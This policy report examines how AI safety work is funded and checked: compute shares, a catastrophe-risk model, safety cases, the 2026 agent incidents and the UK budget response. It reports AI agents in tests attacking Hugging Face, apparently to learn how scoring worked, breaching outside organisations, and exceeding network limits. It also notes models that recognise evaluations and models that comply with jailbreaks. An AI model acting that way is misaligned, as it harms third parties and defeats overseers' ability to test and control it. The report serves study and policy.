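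A fixed share is simple and gives a safety team some certainty, but it doesn't depend on whether there is enough useful work to do, and it could lead a company to run expensive experiments just to meet the target. The Institute for Progress's approach avoids spending on a danger that has not appeared, but it works only if somebody notices when a company has crossed the threshold and the company has staff ready to use the extra resources.

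### Why safety spending is hard to identify

Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to cause harm and more useful, so a company would pay for much of this work anyway. Research into how a model reaches its answers might expose hidden goals, and the same findings might help engineers build a more capable successor. Better ways to supervise agents reduce accidents and let the company sell agents for more demanding jobs.

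A quota would make the problem worse by giving companies a reason to relabel work. A developer that classes 6% of its research compute as safety could reach 20% by relabelling another 14 percentage points of existing research, without changing how it uses its chips. Even without a quota, Anthropic's 6% came from what Gan describes as best-effort labels for one week, and the company says it plans its compute as a total rather than by individual workload.

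Cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or running a finished one, so a regulator could probably verify a minimum share of compute for customers. Telling safety research from capability research is harder because it requires someone to understand the experiment. The AI Futures Project's insistence on transparent safety research helps because it lets outsiders judge the work, but publication could also spread any advances in capability.

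A useful test is whether the company would have done the work even if the work had no effect on sales. The test excludes much valuable safety work, but it identifies the work that most needs protection in a budget negotiation.

### Gan's model of where the compute should come from

Gan's model from November 2026 compares taking extra compute for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. It covers 18 months in which AI advances from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The danger it considers is a permanent loss of human control. At the start, capability research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%, and total compute doubles every six months.

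The model calculates the danger in each month as

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the monthly danger from having a model of a given capability, *k* is the danger from each step up in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time *S* rises by 0.69, the remaining danger halves. *H* is the total danger over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At the starting shares, *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75%.

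Safety compute increases safety knowledge (*S*), with diminishing returns. When 5% of compute is used for safety, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute used for safety. Raising that share from 5% to 14.8% therefore makes knowledge grow only 36% faster.

If the extra compute comes from serving customers, AI advances on the original schedule but customers get less service. If it comes from capability research, progress slows. Halving the research share would delay the end of the period by 4.1 months. Safety researchers would have more time to learn before each new level of capability, but people would also live longer with the danger at each level, and customers would wait longer for better models.

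Whether safety compute should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much compute customers can use once the period ends and capability research no longer needs its chips. If customers can then use 95% of all compute, each month of delay deprives them of a lot, so in the model it is better to take safety compute from them now. If they can use only 45%, as before, they lose little from delay, and it is better to take some compute from capability research. The two options are equally good at 63.5%.

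That threshold assumes that customers lose at most 11.5% of the service's value during the 18 months. If the limit is 34.5%, the threshold rises to 106.5%, so slowing research becomes the less damaging way to get a little more safety compute, however much customers can use later. The same is true at the lower limit if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute does not serve paying customers. This tentatively suggests that extra safety compute there should come from slowing research, although free users account for some of that 73%.

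With the 11.5% limit and safety compute taken from customers' share, devoting a constant 14.8% of compute to safety reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early reduces it to 51%. In that version, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the endpoint. Early use works better because knowledge gained at the start protects people for the rest of the period, and because customers give up less when total compute is smaller.

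If the starting probability is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. The model roughly halves *H* in both cases, and the percentages differ because Gan chose a different starting risk. The second result is therefore not separate evidence that the policy works.

None of these figures is an estimate of the real danger. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a one-year pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40%, the example's figure for a world that requires safety cases. Gan therefore assumed that safety research works well. The main version of the model also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continues, a constant safety share of 14.5% still leaves a 99% probability of catastrophe.

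The model is most useful for showing that a compute share alone is an incomplete policy, because a regulator would also have to decide when developers should use the compute and which activity to take it from. The results cannot show whether a real company would keep to the plan. The developer in the model always follows it and has no investors or ambitions of its own, and the danger of being overtaken is represented only by a 12-month limit on delay.

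### Safety cases before training continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to have a safety case before frontier training continues. Most safety frameworks let a company carry on when the evidence is unclear, as long as its tests haven't shown that a model has reached a dangerous level. Under OpenAI's proposal, the company would have to stop unless it could show that continuing was safe enough.

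A safety case starts with a specific claim, for instance that a model in training cannot escape its test network. The developer then breaks this into smaller claims, for example, that the model lacks the skills to break out, that the network would contain it even if it had them, and that staff would notice an attempt in time. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as the results of attacks by a team that tried to help the model escape. A reviewer looks for gaps in the argument, and if it does not hold, the developer runs more tests or adds safeguards.

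The rule would also affect budgets. A company that cannot train its next model without a convincing safety case has a commercial reason to pay for the people and compute needed to make one. Unlike a fixed percentage set aside for safety, the rule would stop the safety team from having to compete with the product for resources, because the product would depend on the team's work.

Who accepts the case matters, because executives judging their own company's argument are likely to approve it when a competitor is about to release a better model. OpenAI said in a policy blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to any one lab. That implies an outside reviewer with the power to reject a company's case. The position also suits a company that would prefer not to slow down alone, and proposing a general requirement constrains the company little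 until the requirement exists.

The evidence for a safety case may also be inadequate. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that models may be aware of its evaluations, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the result could falsely support a safety case. Anthropic has also said, according to CBS News, that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them properly. A strict rule would require the company to slow training in response, while a lenient one would only lead it to write longer documents.

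### Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023. They scored the companies' public disclosures against a detailed guide. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that thieves would need to copy a model. The average there was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

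A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would get the same score as one with no security. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the company has kept its word. This is a flaw in the commitment as well as in the company's reporting.

OpenAI's high score shows how a developer can do well in such rankings by keeping commitments to publish policies and run tests, while dropping one that would have taken chips away from its products. The study scored eight commitments, but not OpenAI's pledge of compute to its Superalignment team. A year before the study appeared, staff said the company had left the team short of compute.

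Companies also report on themselves. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists a policy for disclosing security flaws, rewards for people who find them and an email address for reporting safety problems. Outsiders can confirm that these exist, but the list would look much the same after a deep budget cut because it does not show how many people handle the reports or how quickly they fix the problems.

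### Which commitments are costly to abandon

A company's promise to give its safety team computing power is among the easiest to break. Executives can redirect the chips in an afternoon, the company benefits at once, and outsiders may not find out for months. Executives are most tempted to do this when chips are scarce, which is also when the safety team most needs a guarantee. Fortune's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) suggests that mission statements are no harder to change.

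Weakening a published framework is a little riskier for a developer, because critics can compare the old and new texts. Anthropic received plenty of criticism for version 3.0 of its framework, but the change did not deter investors, and eight months later the company was preparing to sell shares at a possible valuation of up to $2 trillion.

Commitments are harder to abandon when someone outside the company would lose something if they were dropped and can object. A business customer whose contract requires monitoring can sue or leave if the monitoring stops. Control rights written into a company's share structure take legal work to remove, though Anthropic's protect safety only as long as the founders or trustees want them to. A legal ban on training without an accepted safety case would be even harder to ignore. Some spending cannot be reversed, because a company cannot take back research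 it has published.

Developers could make a compute pledge much more credible by giving up control of the compute. A company could pay a cloud provider in advance for a stated number of chip-hours and assign them to an outside research group. If executives later changed their minds, they would have to break a contract to get the chip-hours back.

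## How incidents lead to new or larger programmes

An incident can lead a government to fund safety work that argument alone had not persuaded it to fund. In October 2025 the British government planned a flat budget for UK AISI until 2030. A year later, after AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' computers, it promised the institute another £120 million. The American centre had no confirmed funding increase by early December, despite the same incidents that summer.

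### From event to programme

An incident usually leads to a lasting programme only if people notice it and agree on a cause, someone has a proposal ready, and the government has an occasion to allocate money. The programme then has to keep going after public and political attention moves elsewhere.

People are less likely to notice an AI incident than a plane crash. An agent that exceeds its limits leaves no wreckage, so outsiders learn about it only if the developer or the victim tells them. The wording of a report can also matter more than the harm. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post by the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports of AI failures. The post called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later a Guardian headline cited the post as a study.

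Which programme gets money after an incident depends partly on what people blame. If an agent under test attacks a real company and people blame the model's behaviour, alignment researchers have a good case for more funding. If they blame a badly isolated test network, the developer should pay to fix it. If they blame the victim's old software, the money should go to cyber defence. This is one reason people argue about how to describe incidents. Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable said that describing agents as rogue is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026).

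Officials rarely have time to design a new body in the weeks after an incident, so they look for a plan that already has a cost estimate and a department willing to run it. If the incident happens just after a budget closes, the plan may have to wait a year for funding, by which time ministers may have other priorities. Even a funded plan can fail if the new body cannot hire staff or get its funding renewed.

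### What three theories predict

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). The public discovers a problem with alarm and expects a quick solution, then realises what a solution would require and gradually loses interest, often before the problem is solved. Downs thought that bodies founded while interest is high usually outlast it. On this theory, advocates have a short time to found a programme, and its managers then have to run it for years with little public interest.

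The political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that problems, proposals and political conditions develop largely separately. A policy window opens when advocates can bring all three together, perhaps because a disaster has drawn attention to the problem or an election has brought in sympathetic ministers. Some windows open on a schedule, such as when a budget is due. If Kingdon is right, the remedy a government adopts after a disaster will often be one that advocates were already promoting.

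Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and widely noticed events that put a problem on the political agenda. Congress discussed prevention more after earthquakes than after hurricanes. Birkland attributed the difference to an organised community of scientists and engineers who worked on earthquakes and had proposals to offer. This suggests that an AI incident will most help work that organised experts already support.

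All three theories are easier to apply after the event than before it. Something alarming happens in most years, so a historian can nearly always find an incident that came shortly before a new programme. A fair test has to include incidents that were not followed by a new programme.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The summer's best-known incident began in July 2026 during an OpenAI safety test, which measured the hacking skills of about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

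Hugging Face publicly disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked. OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests since April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). TechRadar reported that by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and that Meta and Google had each disclosed one escape from a test environment. In several cases, the same outside company, Irregular, was evaluating the agents. More testing would not have been enough to fix the problem, because some of the tests had themselves caused harm.

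The developers responded faster than governments. OpenAI paused training aimed at its next products for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations, paused its riskier training for several weeks, and moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, the group costs about $75 million a year, more than seven times the American centre's budget.

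A second round of pauses followed in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced it to an agent that had gone beyond its network limits during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

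| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | OpenAI |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses breaches of three organisations | Anadolu Agency |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces its two-week training pause | Axios |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run | OpenAI |
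| 31 August | Anthropic describes its pauses | Anthropic |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops a training run after an agent exceeds its limits | Press Trust of India |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause for its most capable models | Associated Press |
| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra's October release | Reuters |
| 22 October | Governments and companies shut down websites over flaws in PHP | AFP |
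| 24 October | Britain outlines its AI security package | AFP |
| 28 October | Chancellor delivers the Budget | AFP |

The companies could act within weeks because their managers already controlled the staff and the chips. But a pause is not a programme, because it reduces the danger while it lasts and then leaves the company with only what it built or learned in the meantime. Moving engineers could have a longer effect if the company does not move them back when a product falls behind. OpenAI said it would resume the training it paused in September only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Such a condition is better than a fixed date if someone outside the company can check whether it has been met.

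### The British package of October 2026

The government outlined its package on 24 October and included it in the Budget four days later. techUK puts the funding for AI security at more than £415 million. Professional Security also reports £40 million for a unit that will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

| Part of the package | Sum | What existed before |
|---|---|---|
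| AI Security Institute | £120 million | The institute itself; techUK had asked for more money for it |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | No laboratory |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Some surveillance, which the money will strengthen |
| National Cyber Shield, first phase | £60 million | A plan announced in April |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | No centre, though it will belong to the existing National Cyber Security Centre |
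| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | No unit |

HM Treasury's announcement does not say which years UK AISI's £120 million covers, though it gives a period of three years for the £23 million promised to a different body, the AI Economics Institute. UK AISI already expected £60 million a year. Receiving all the new money in one year would triple its budget for that year, while spreading it evenly over the three years to 2029/30 would raise the budget to £100 million a year. The money would be much easier to spend well if spread over three years, because an institute with little more than 100 technical staff cannot triple in size in a year.

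UK AISI and the agentic unit, which together get £160 million, are the clearest AI safety programmes in the package. The cyber programmes will mostly use AI to find and fix vulnerabilities in software, regardless of who might exploit them. The laboratory will use AI to detect outbreaks and speed up work on vaccines. Eastern Eye reports that the laboratory's remit includes biological threats that more powerful AI could create, so some of its work may count as AI safety.

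OpenAI and Anthropic will supply the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits, not cash. According to Arab48's *بريطانيا تنشئ مختبرًا للأمن البيولوجي بدعم من "أوبن إيه آي" و"أنثروبيك* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to advanced models for biological research. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The £300m in the headline of Paul's news report, *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, combines these contributions with the government's £100 million.

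Adding the credits to the laboratory's funding overstates what it can buy, because it cannot use them to pay a biologist or equip a bench. The credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value. If running a model costs its developer half the selling price, £200 million of credits costs the two companies £100 million. The laboratory may also design its methods around the companies' models and then have to pay full price when the credits run out. Access to specialised models is a more distinctive contribution, because money alone might not secure it.

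### Whether the incidents caused the package

The PHP shutdowns are the easiest cause to rule out. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* reports that a researcher at the security company Calif, with help from OpenAI's systems, found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that much of the web depends on. Paul reported that on 22 October governments and companies took websites offline while they repaired them, and that 32 British government services went down. Eastern Eye found no reports of successful attacks at that point.

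The government outlined its package two days later, which was too little time to create it. The Treasury has to settle Budget measures well before the speech so that the official forecaster can take account of them. OpenAI and Anthropic also had to agree to supply credits. The shutdowns probably drew more attention to the announcement and may have made the spending harder to oppose.

The summer's incidents are a more plausible cause because they happened about three months before the Budget, when ministers still had time to change their plans. The best evidence that they had an effect is the National Agentic Security Unit, whose job closely matches what had gone wrong. On 12 October, ten days before the shutdowns, the government said it was preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI, according to WAM.

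Other parts of the package predate the attack on Hugging Face. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, announced the National Cyber Shield in April. Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats* reports that he spoke after Anthropic delayed the public release of its Mythos model, which had found thousands of weaknesses in common software. The government promised £90 million for smaller firms' cyber defences at the same time, according to the Cabinet Office's *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*. Ordinary attacks were also increasing. The National Cyber Security Centre had handled more than 200 nationally significant incidents in a year, double the previous year's number, and most came from hostile states.

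This episode fits Kingdon's theory well, because Jarvis had a plan and the Budget gave him a chance to fund its first phase. It also shows that an AI company's demonstration of a dangerous capability can lead to a programme even when no accident has happened.

The biosecurity money is the largest item in the package but has the weakest link to the summer's publicised incidents, none of which involved a pathogen. Ministers may have thought that public alarm about AI would help them fund work against a danger they already worried about, or they may have planned the laboratory for unrelated reasons.

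The extra money for UK AISI is the hardest to explain. The 2025 plan kept its budget flat, so something must have changed afterwards, and the incidents are an obvious candidate. But according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026), this was also John Healey's first Budget as Chancellor, and new Chancellors often want to change their predecessors' plans. TechRadar reported that in September President Trump had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models until American testers had examined them. British ministers then negotiated to keep the institute's access, and a better-funded institute might have seemed more valuable to the Americans. techUK's request may also have helped.

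The incidents probably increased the institute's funding and led to the agentic unit, while most of the cyber and biosecurity money was provided for other reasons. This could be checked against the Treasury's internal papers. If officials had already proposed the £120 million by 15 July, the incidents did not prompt the request, though they may still have helped it succeed.

### Why the same summer did not raise the American budget

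The American centre had some of the same advantages. Obernolte cited the Hugging Face attack in Congress within days, and proposals to enlarge the centre were ready. But those proposals could only authorise funding, not provide it.

Congress passed the September stopgap funding bill nearly seven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The bill was an opportunity to fund the centre, but nobody secured an exception for it. Britain's government could add £120 million to its Budget because it normally controls a majority in Parliament, whereas an American supporter had to persuade both parties to reopen a bill meant to avoid arguments over spending.

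The contrast shows that a dramatic incident is not enough to enlarge a testing body, but it does not prove that the budget process made the difference, because the two governments differ in many other ways. The Trump administration is wary of anything that might slow American developers, and the British institute was already larger and better established. Congress could still raise the centre's funding when the stopgap expires on 11 December or in the next full-year bill. If Downs is right, the attack on Hugging Face will by then be a weaker argument for doing so than it was in July.

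### Whether fewer incidents would show that a programme works

A programme founded after an incident will eventually have to show results, and its supporters may want to cite a fall in incidents. Abraham and colleagues show that this would be unreliable evidence. They examined 75 self-driving incidents that the press reported between July 2014 and February 2025, and chose 17 events that might have changed the trend, including three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions and three company decisions. For each event, they compared the average level of reported incidents in the six months before it with the level in the six months after.

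None of the 17 events had a statistically significant effect after the researchers corrected for running so many tests. They had expected eight of the events to reduce incidents. Reported incidents fell after three of those eight and rose after four.

Regulators and companies may have had an effect despite this null result. The database contained no incident in 57% of months and never more than four in one month, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. Companies also reacted so quickly that the period after a crash included the response to it. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving tests within nine days of a fatal crash in 2018.

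Press reports can make an improvement look like a deterioration. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, the number of incidents in the press-based database rose because coverage increased. Yet Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, according to the reports that California requires from companies testing such vehicles. Over the whole period compared, the correlation between the press-based and official counts was only 0.12.

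Spikes in the self-driving series also faded almost completely within a month. A government that founds a programme at the height of a spike will therefore probably see incidents fall soon afterwards, whether or not the programme is effective.

The same study examined 22 attempts to govern deepfakes. It found that risk fell significantly after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020, but not after the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety, or the start of the EU's AI Act. It concludes that rules work better when they reach a company that controls distribution. That is plausible, but the TikTok result is weak support for it. The database had only about 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at that time, so the three months before the change and the three months after it would each have contained about one incident. The same method also found that a Facebook competition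 to build better deepfake detectors was significantly harmful.

The agents in the summer's incidents belonged to known developers that could shut them down, so those incidents are more like the self-driving cases than the deepfake ones, in which the tools spread through copies that no company can recall. A testing body could therefore follow California's example by requiring reports from every developer and collecting a measure of use, such as the hours agents run. If incidents double while agent-hours quadruple, the number of incidents per agent-hour has halved. According to TechRadar, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, has said the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is likely to include rules on reporting AI incidents.

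### How one nuclear safety programme lasted

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but American power companies feared that another accident might end their industry. Later that year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which still inspects American nuclear plants.

Nuclear companies could agree to work on one cause of the Three Mile Island accident, which was that lessons from one plant did not reach the others. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in a similar way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, but nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island. The job of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) was to collect such lessons, set training standards and send experienced staff from one company to inspect another's plants. This work continued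 every year whether or not there was an accident, so INPO still had a purpose after public attention faded.

INPO's funding has also been steady. Every American company that operates a nuclear plant belongs to the institute and pays dues, so INPO doesn't depend on an annual vote in Congress. The companies have a financial reason to care about one another's safety, because federal law makes each of them contribute to compensation after a serious accident at any American plant. Joseph Rees called his study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) for this reason.

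INPO needed more than goodwill to influence plants. Chief executives learn how their plants' ratings compare with others, which embarrasses those at the bottom, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to close plants reinforces both pressures. Rees describes how managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania resisted INPO's criticism for years. The Commission shut the plant in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty, and INPO then had enough influence to help force out the company's leaders.

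INPO has lasted a long time, but its inspections do not catch every danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse discovered a deep hole that acid had eaten in the reactor's lid, which INPO's inspections had missed. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which makes staff more willing to admit mistakes but prevents the public from judging the inspectors.

Frontier AI developers could copy the dues and regular inspections of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American power companies set up after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They may have a similar shared interest, since an incident at one company brings scrutiny to all of them. But most American power companies in 1979 had regional monopolies and could share lessons without losing customers, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same buyers, and a full account of an agent's failure might show a rival how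 the agent works. Britain and the United States also have no AI regulator that can close a developer as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant, so a developer that disliked its inspection report could leave the scheme.

### The case against reacting to the last incident

Incidents are a poor guide to where additional funding should go. The most dramatic event of a year may not reflect the greatest danger, and some dangers give little warning before they cause enormous harm. A government that waits for an incident will neglect these dangers, as well as harms that build up slowly without a single shocking event, such as dependence on unreliable medical advice from chatbots.

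Hurried spending can also be wasteful. The British package expands one institute and starts or enlarges several other bodies that need experts in AI and security. These experts are scarce, so the agentic unit may fill its posts by hiring people from UK AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre, in which case the government would gain less capacity than it announced.

Developers can also overreact. When Anthropic stopped outside cyber evaluations, it lowered the chance of another test going wrong, but for several weeks it learned less about its models' hacking skills. If every disclosure leads to a disruptive pause or a political attack, companies will have a reason to look less hard for incidents and to report fewer of them.

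An incident can be evidence about how large a danger is. Suppose officials think there is a 90% chance that a certain kind of incident has a 1% probability each year, and a 10% chance that its probability is 20%. Their overall estimate is 2.9% a year. If the incident happens in the first year, they should now think the higher figure is about 69% likely, and their overall estimate should rise to about 14%. A safeguard that prevents a fixed share of such incidents is then worth nearly five times as much. Officials who had been sure from the start that the probability was 20% would have no reason to change their estimate or the budget.

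By this standard, the Hugging Face attack justified more spending on controlling agents, because few people outside the field had expected hundreds of them to cooperate in attacking a real company. It provided much less evidence about the risk from engineered viruses. The biosecurity spending may still be justified, but ministers need a separate argument for it.

If Downs and Kingdon are right, money for prevention is easiest to get just after an incident, so advocates who refuse it then may get none. They can instead accept it and spend much of it on skills that are useful against several dangers, such as running tests safely or investigating what an agent has done. UK AISI's £120 million suits this better than the agentic unit's £40 million, because the institute can move testers to a new danger without asking for a new mandate.

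Governments could also do more of the planning before an incident happens. A finance ministry could approve costed plans in a quiet year and hold a small reserve to release if, for example, a developer's agents break into an outside network again. The ministry would choose between the plans before any news coverage of the incident, and a testing body would not have to wait until the next Budget for funding.

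## Who checks the programmes and what they can show

The managers of a safety programme can account for every pound they spend, follow every rule and still prevent no harm. Anyone checking a programme therefore has to look separately at its spending, its staff's conduct and its results. Governments have long-established ways of checking spending. Results matter most when a programme comes up for renewal, but they are much harder to check.

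### Money, conduct and results

In Britain, the most senior official in each department answers personally to Parliament for the department's spending. The National Audit Office audits the accounts and can also study whether a programme is good value. In the United States, NIST answers to the congressional committees that fund it, and Congress can have it audited by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. An auditor could confirm that NIST spent the testing centre's $10 million lawfully without learning whether the tests were good.

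| What is checked | Who answers to whom | Main evidence | Possible sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money | Officials to Parliament or Congress | Audited accounts | Public criticism, new conditions or a smaller budget |
| A developer's money | Executives to directors and shareholders | Company accounts, which rarely separate out safety | Dismissal of executives |
| Public testers' conduct | Staff to ministers or a cabinet secretary | Security records and agreements with developers | Dismissal, or loss of access to models |
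| A developer's conduct | The company to regulators, where a law requires it | Incident reports and published frameworks | Fines |
| Results | Both kinds of programme to whoever pays for them | Published tests and records of repairs | Refusal to renew the funding |

Testers' conduct includes reporting their findings honestly, protecting a company's secrets and running tests safely. A developer's conduct also includes following its own safety framework. An organisation can do well on one kind of check and badly on another. A laboratory with perfect financial accounts might suppress an embarrassing finding, and an honest laboratory might spend years on tests that no developer uses.

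### What the Year 2000 bug shows about prevention

Many twentieth-century computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. A payroll program might have calculated that an employee born in 1960 was minus 60 years old. Governments and companies spent years finding and correcting such faults, which the US Commerce Department estimated cost about $100 billion in America alone.

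Little went wrong when the date arrived. Banks, power stations and air traffic control kept working almost everywhere. But in Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated pregnant women's ages and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their chance of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The small number of serious computer failures at New Year 2000 could mean either that the Y2K repairs had prevented a disaster or that there had never been much danger. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the spending was wasteful, partly because countries and small businesses that did little to prepare also had few problems. Defenders of the work reply that these countries relied less on old, specially written software and benefited from repairs that international suppliers had already made.

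Engineers had better evidence than the lack of disasters, because they could set the clock forward on a copy of a system and see whether it failed. If the copy failed before a repair and worked afterwards, the repair had fixed a real fault. These tests could not show that all $100 billion was well spent, because some faults were trivial and others would have been cheaper to fix after they appeared.

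AI testers can check whether a safeguard fixes a particular flaw by attacking the model before and after the developer adds the safeguard. They cannot see the whole danger in advance, because it depends on what criminals try and what future models can do.

### What different counts can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | The programme is active | Whether the tests matter or anyone uses the results |
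| Flaws fixed | Developers acted on specific findings | How serious the flaws were, and whether developers would have found them anyway |
| Safeguards changed | A model resists known attacks better than before | Whether attackers will find another way |
| Harm avoided | The benefit that justifies the budget | Almost everything, unless the estimate's assumptions are public |

The American centre's work on chemistry is an example of the first measure. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a standard set of 600 questions whose answers could help with either legitimate or dangerous chemistry. Scale AI, a company that builds tests, developed it with the centre and tried it on roughly 30 frontier models. The best models answered about 67% of the questions accurately. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that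 it might have a dangerous use.

The last finding is useful because it shows developers a problem they can fix. If they changed their models and a repeat test found that the models refused more of the dangerous questions while still helping legitimate chemists, the partnership would have evidence that its work had an effect, not just a count of the questions and models it had tested.

The number of flaws fixed is a better measure, and there is some public evidence that UK AISI finds them. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* looked at system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This probably means UK AISI was contributing more, though it also had more than three times as many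 staff. But developers write the cards, and they may have kept private some flaws that CAISI reported.

Officials could learn more by examining a random sample of UK AISI's reports to developers. For each report, they could ask whether the developer already knew about the flaw, what it changed, how long the change took, and whether the flaw came back in the next model. This would require access to confidential records, but officials could publish totals without revealing how any attack works. The study should also include false alarms, since the institute might otherwise gain credit for reporting as many minor problems as possible.

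Estimating harm avoided requires several more steps. Suppose that an attack on a model works in 40% of attempts and that a new safeguard cuts this to 5%. If criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, the safeguard prevents 350 successes. If one success in 100 causes a loss of $1 million, the safeguard avoids an average of $3.5 million of harm a year. If there was a 50% chance that the developer would have fixed the flaw without the testers, the testers deserve credit for half of that, or $1.75 million. Only the first two figures come from a test. Criminals who meet the new safeguard may also switch to a different attack or model.

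A programme should therefore report measured changes in safeguards and give any estimate of avoided harm as a range.

### How the American centre stopped publishing

CAISI used to publish enough for outsiders to check some of its claims. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that under a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates", and readers could compare his claim with the figures.

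On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave security agencies a larger role in testing. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carried a Wall Street Journal report. CAISI kept testing models internally.

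The halt had exceptions. In July CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, finding that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks. Scale published DualChem in October. But Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had directed it in its AI plan to study both. CAISI has no public rule for what it releases, so outsiders cannot tell whether it withheld a report or never wrote one.

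There are good security reasons for withholding some of this work. A list of the weaknesses that American testers have found could help criminals copy an attack, and a hostile state could learn from it which weaknesses the testers have missed. Test questions also lose their value if developers train models on them, so Scale kept DualChem's questions private.

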